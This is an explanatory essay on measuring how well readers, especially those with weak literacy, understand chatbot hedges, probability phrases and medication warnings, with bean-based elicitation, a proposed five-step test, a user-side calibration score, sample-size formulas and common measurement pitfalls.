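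*Touching beliefs* (Maffioli and Mohanan, 2018) compared two ways for people to show how likely they think something is, using either 20 beans or a touchscreen slider. The study interviewed 300 adults in villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. A third had no schooling, and another 17% had only finished primary school. As a person moved the slider, the picture at one end grew and the picture at the other end shrank. At a 75% chance of rain, for example, the picture of rain was three times as large as the other picture. The interviewer read the chosen number aloud.

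The researchers then checked whether people's answers followed some basic rules of probability:

| Question | Rule | People who broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the Ganges dry up tomorrow? | the answer should be 0% | 0% |
| Will Diwali be a public holiday next year? | the answer should be 100% | 5% |
| Will you go to the market within two days? Within two weeks? | two days can't be more likely | 9% |
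| Would you be alive in ten years with diabetes? Without it? | survival shouldn't be more likely with diabetes | 1% |

The 9% may be too high. About a third of those people gave two answers less than five points apart, and some may have thought the second question was about an extra trip.

People did less well when they had to work out a probability. With two red balls and three black ones, the chance of drawing a red ball is 40%, but the average answer was 34.5% and answers varied widely (a standard deviation of 17 points). The results show that most people could express "impossible", "certain" and "more likely than", but not that they could distinguish 5% from 10%. Nobody took a reading test, and half the participants had more than primary schooling.

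Beans and the slider produced very similar answers. People who used the slider rated it as easier, at 2.3 out of 10 for difficulty compared with 3.4 for beans, but they had an interviewer beside them. Maffioli and Mohanan cite a web survey in which sliders caused more problems for people with less education, so a slider may not work as well in an unsupervised online questionnaire.

Answers that follow all the rules can still be far from the truth. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviours* (Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues, 2024) reports that Malawians aged 45 and over put their own chance of surviving the next five years at around 50%, while life tables suggest about 85%. In a randomised trial, some villagers saw videos and pictures showing that people now live longer. A year later, they rated other people's chances of survival higher than the control group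 did and were less likely to have risky sex, but their estimates of their own survival hadn't changed.

Some patients may accept that a side effect is rare for other people without applying this to themselves. A tester could therefore ask patients both how many of 20 people taking the medicine would get the side effect and how likely they are to get it themselves.

Beans are too coarse a measure for the rarest risks, though. "Rare" on a European leaflet means less than one person in 1,000, while one bean out of 20 means 5%, at least 50 times as much. For risks this small, a tester could ask whether the side effect would happen to one person on a full bus, in a full cinema or in a full football stadium. This question would need testing too, since it only works if people know roughly how many seats a stadium has.

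### A proposed test for chatbots

No regulator seems to require tests like these for chatbots. The design proposed here combines parts of those tests, and nobody has tried it.

Researchers would recruit in person, through clinics, food banks and adult education classes, and explain the study aloud. They would test each participant's reading in the chatbot's language and, if it is different, in the participant's strongest language. This would distinguish an immigrant accountant who reads well only in another language from a native speaker who reads poorly. Researchers would report these two groups separately and include people who read below fourth-grade level.

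A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the developer would collect perhaps 50 real answers containing hedges, probability phrases and warnings. Participants would see a few of them on a phone, at their normal length. The interviewer would ask all questions aloud, so participants would only have to read the chatbot's answers. For a voice assistant, the answers would be spoken as well.

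With the answer about ibuprofen and heartburn, the tasks for the five steps might look like this:

| Step | Task | Successful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the answer at your own speed and give back the phone. What did it tell you? | mentions the warning without help |
| Decode | Here is the answer again. What are "black stools"? | explains the words |
| Take the intended strength | How many of 20 people taking this would get serious bleeding? | puts down no beans, or one at most |
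| Connect | Which part was the chatbot unsure about? | points to the cause of the heartburn |
| Act | It's Sunday and your stools are black. Show me what you would do. | stops the tablets and gets help that day |

The interviewer has to find out first whether participants noticed the warning, because any question about it would draw attention to it. A person might notice the warning and forget it a minute later, so the interviewer would then ask whether the answer said when to stop the tablets. Some participants should see a version without the warning, to measure how many claim to remember one that wasn't there, as some people did in the experiment with AI labels.

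The version without the warning would also show how many people would have gone to a doctor anyway. Since the warning contains an "if", the interviewer should add a second situation in which the person has heartburn but no black stools. Someone who stops the tablets in both situations has understood that there is a danger, but not when it applies.

To see how the steps combine, suppose that 80% of users notice a warning, 70% of those can explain it, and 60% of those who can explain it act on it. These figures are invented. Out of 1,000 users, 800 notice the warning, 560 can explain it and 336 act on it:

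0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336

The warning therefore works for about 34% of users. A study that showed people the warning and asked them to explain it might report around 70%. Better wording alone couldn't solve the problem, because the warning would work for only 48% of users even if everyone who noticed it could explain it. Making sure that everyone noticed the original wording would raise the figure from 34% to 42%.

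All three percentages have to come from the same people. Those who miss a warning may also be least able to explain it, so it would be misleading to take the first percentage from an eye-tracking study of students and the second from patients in a clinic.

The pass mark could combine the strictest existing rules. For weak readers as a group, the lower end of the confidence interval would have to be above the target, and the share who misread the warning in a dangerous way would have to be 5% or less. A small study can't show that dangerous misreadings are that rare. Even if none of 20 people made one, the true rate could be as high as 14%. If none of 152 did, the rate would probably be below 2%.

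### User-side calibration error

Hedges need a different score, because a hedge can be right for one chatbot and wrong for another. The interviewer could put 20 beans on the table and ask, "If the chatbot said 'probably' in 20 answers, how many of them would be right?" Researchers would compare this with how often such answers really are right. User-side calibration error is the average gap between the two:

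user-side calibration error = average of | user's estimate for a phrase − accuracy of answers with that phrase |

The vertical bars mean that a gap counts as positive in either direction. In this invented example, two users judge three phrases:

| Phrase | Answers that are right | Amina's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sure | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| probably | 70% | 85% | 70% |
| possibly | 40% | 50% | 70% |
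| Average gap | | 10 points | 17 points |

Researchers should calculate each person's gaps before averaging. If half of the users take "probably" to mean 50% and the other half 90%, their estimates average to the correct 70%, although every user is 20 points off. It also helps to report whether each person trusts the phrases too much, as Amina does with all three, or too little, because trusting a wrong dose usually harms a patient more than double-checking a right one.

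The list should include plain answers, which Rathi and colleagues' overreliance formula leaves out, since people tend to rely on them as much as on answers that sound certain. The accuracy figures should come from the kind of question the user would ask, because a chatbot's answers with "probably" may be right more often about geography than about medicine. Each figure should also be based on many answers. If 70 out of 100 answers with "probably" are right, the true accuracy could be from about 60% to 78%.

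A user can have a low error without being able to tell the phrases apart. Ben puts all three at 70%. If the real figures were 75%, 70% and 65%, his error would be only about three points. The test needs a second score for the order. For each pair of phrases, a user gets one point for giving the higher estimate to the more accurate phrase and half a point for a tie. Amina gets 100% of the points and Ben gets 50%, the same as someone guessing would get on average.

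The third question is whether people act differently when an answer is hedged. Participants could answer a set of questions with the chatbot's help and choose each time whether to accept its answer or check it. Checking should involve a small inconvenience, such as a two-minute wait, because people check more readily when it takes no effort. They could check by asking a person in the next room, since having them read web pages would make the test measure reading again. If they check answers with "possibly" much more often than answers with "I'm sure", the hedges are working as intended.

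Scores that compare a model's phrases with its own confidence can't replace any of these measurements, because they contain no information about readers.

### How many people it takes

Suppose that 60% of weak readers understand a warning and a developer hopes to raise this to 75% with a new version. Half of the participants see the old version and half see the new one. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and accept a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. The number of people needed in each group is

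n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25))² ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test, 0.84 from the 80% power, and 0.675 is the average of 60% and 75%. The result is about 152 people per group, or 304 in total. With 20 people per group, as in a leaflet test, researchers would detect this improvement only about one time in six.

All 304 participants have to be weak readers. If weak readers make up 26% of adults, a researcher would have to recruit almost 1,200 people at random to find enough of them, so recruiting them directly is much cheaper. Each additional language would need another 304 weak readers.

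Showing that a new version narrows the gap between weak and strong readers takes even more people. If strong readers stay at 85% with both versions while weak readers improve from 60% to 75%, researchers need about 240 people in each of four groups, or 960 in all. Many studies that found no significant difference between reading groups were far smaller. These numbers are for one result per person. Several answers from the same person help, but less than the same number of answers from different people.

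### How the measurements can go wrong

A task that involves numbers may measure numeracy instead of understanding. Many of Kandula and colleagues' clinic patients struggled with percentages. If someone like that gives a strange figure for "unlikely", the problem could be the word or the number. Using beans reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as the question about the five balls showed. A few practice questions with known answers can help separate the two. Someone who puts down five beans for the river drying up tomorrow probably hasn't understood the task, so their answer for "unlikely" is hard to interpret. Researchers should still report how many people failed the practice questions, because those people also use chatbots.

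Online panels create the opposite problem, since weak readers are less likely to join them and more likely to fail the checks for careless participants. An interviewer can ask whether someone is tired, confused or just bored, but an online form can only exclude them. Suppose that 25 out of 100 volunteers are weak readers, and that 60% of them understand a hedge, compared with 90% of the others. The average for all 100 is 82.5%. If an attention check removes 20 of the weak readers, the average rises to 88%, and only five weak readers are left, too few to show the problem.

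Translated questions may not be equally difficult. For example, a comparison based on the climate panel's Chinese mistranslation of "unlikely" would have made Chinese readers seem to understand less than they did. RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation, reports that EU officials have a similar worry about leaflets, because translation can undo the plain wording developed through user tests.

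One way to detect this is to compare people who do equally well on the rest of the test. If French and German speakers both get eight out of ten other questions right, but 85% of the French speakers and 55% of the German speakers understand "unlikely", the German wording is the first thing to check. Test designers call this kind of gap differential item functioning. Reading tests have the same weakness. Spanish spelling is so regular that people can pronounce many words they don't know, so a Spanish version of REALM would make some weak readers look strong.

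Language models may also be poor substitutes for human readers in these tests, although they cost less and are easier to schedule. The simulated readers that Band and colleagues used had learned from a larger model's forecasts, not from people who read poorly, and models interpret some phrases, such as "possible", differently from people.

A model doesn't get tired halfway through an answer or think "stools" means furniture, as a weak reader might. Even if told to imitate a weak reader, it might make the wrong mistakes. Before using a model in place of weak readers, researchers would have to collect answers from real ones and show that the model predicts their mistakes on phrases it hasn't seen. Without that evidence, a model can still help find confusing questions before the interviews start, but its answers aren't data about weak readers.
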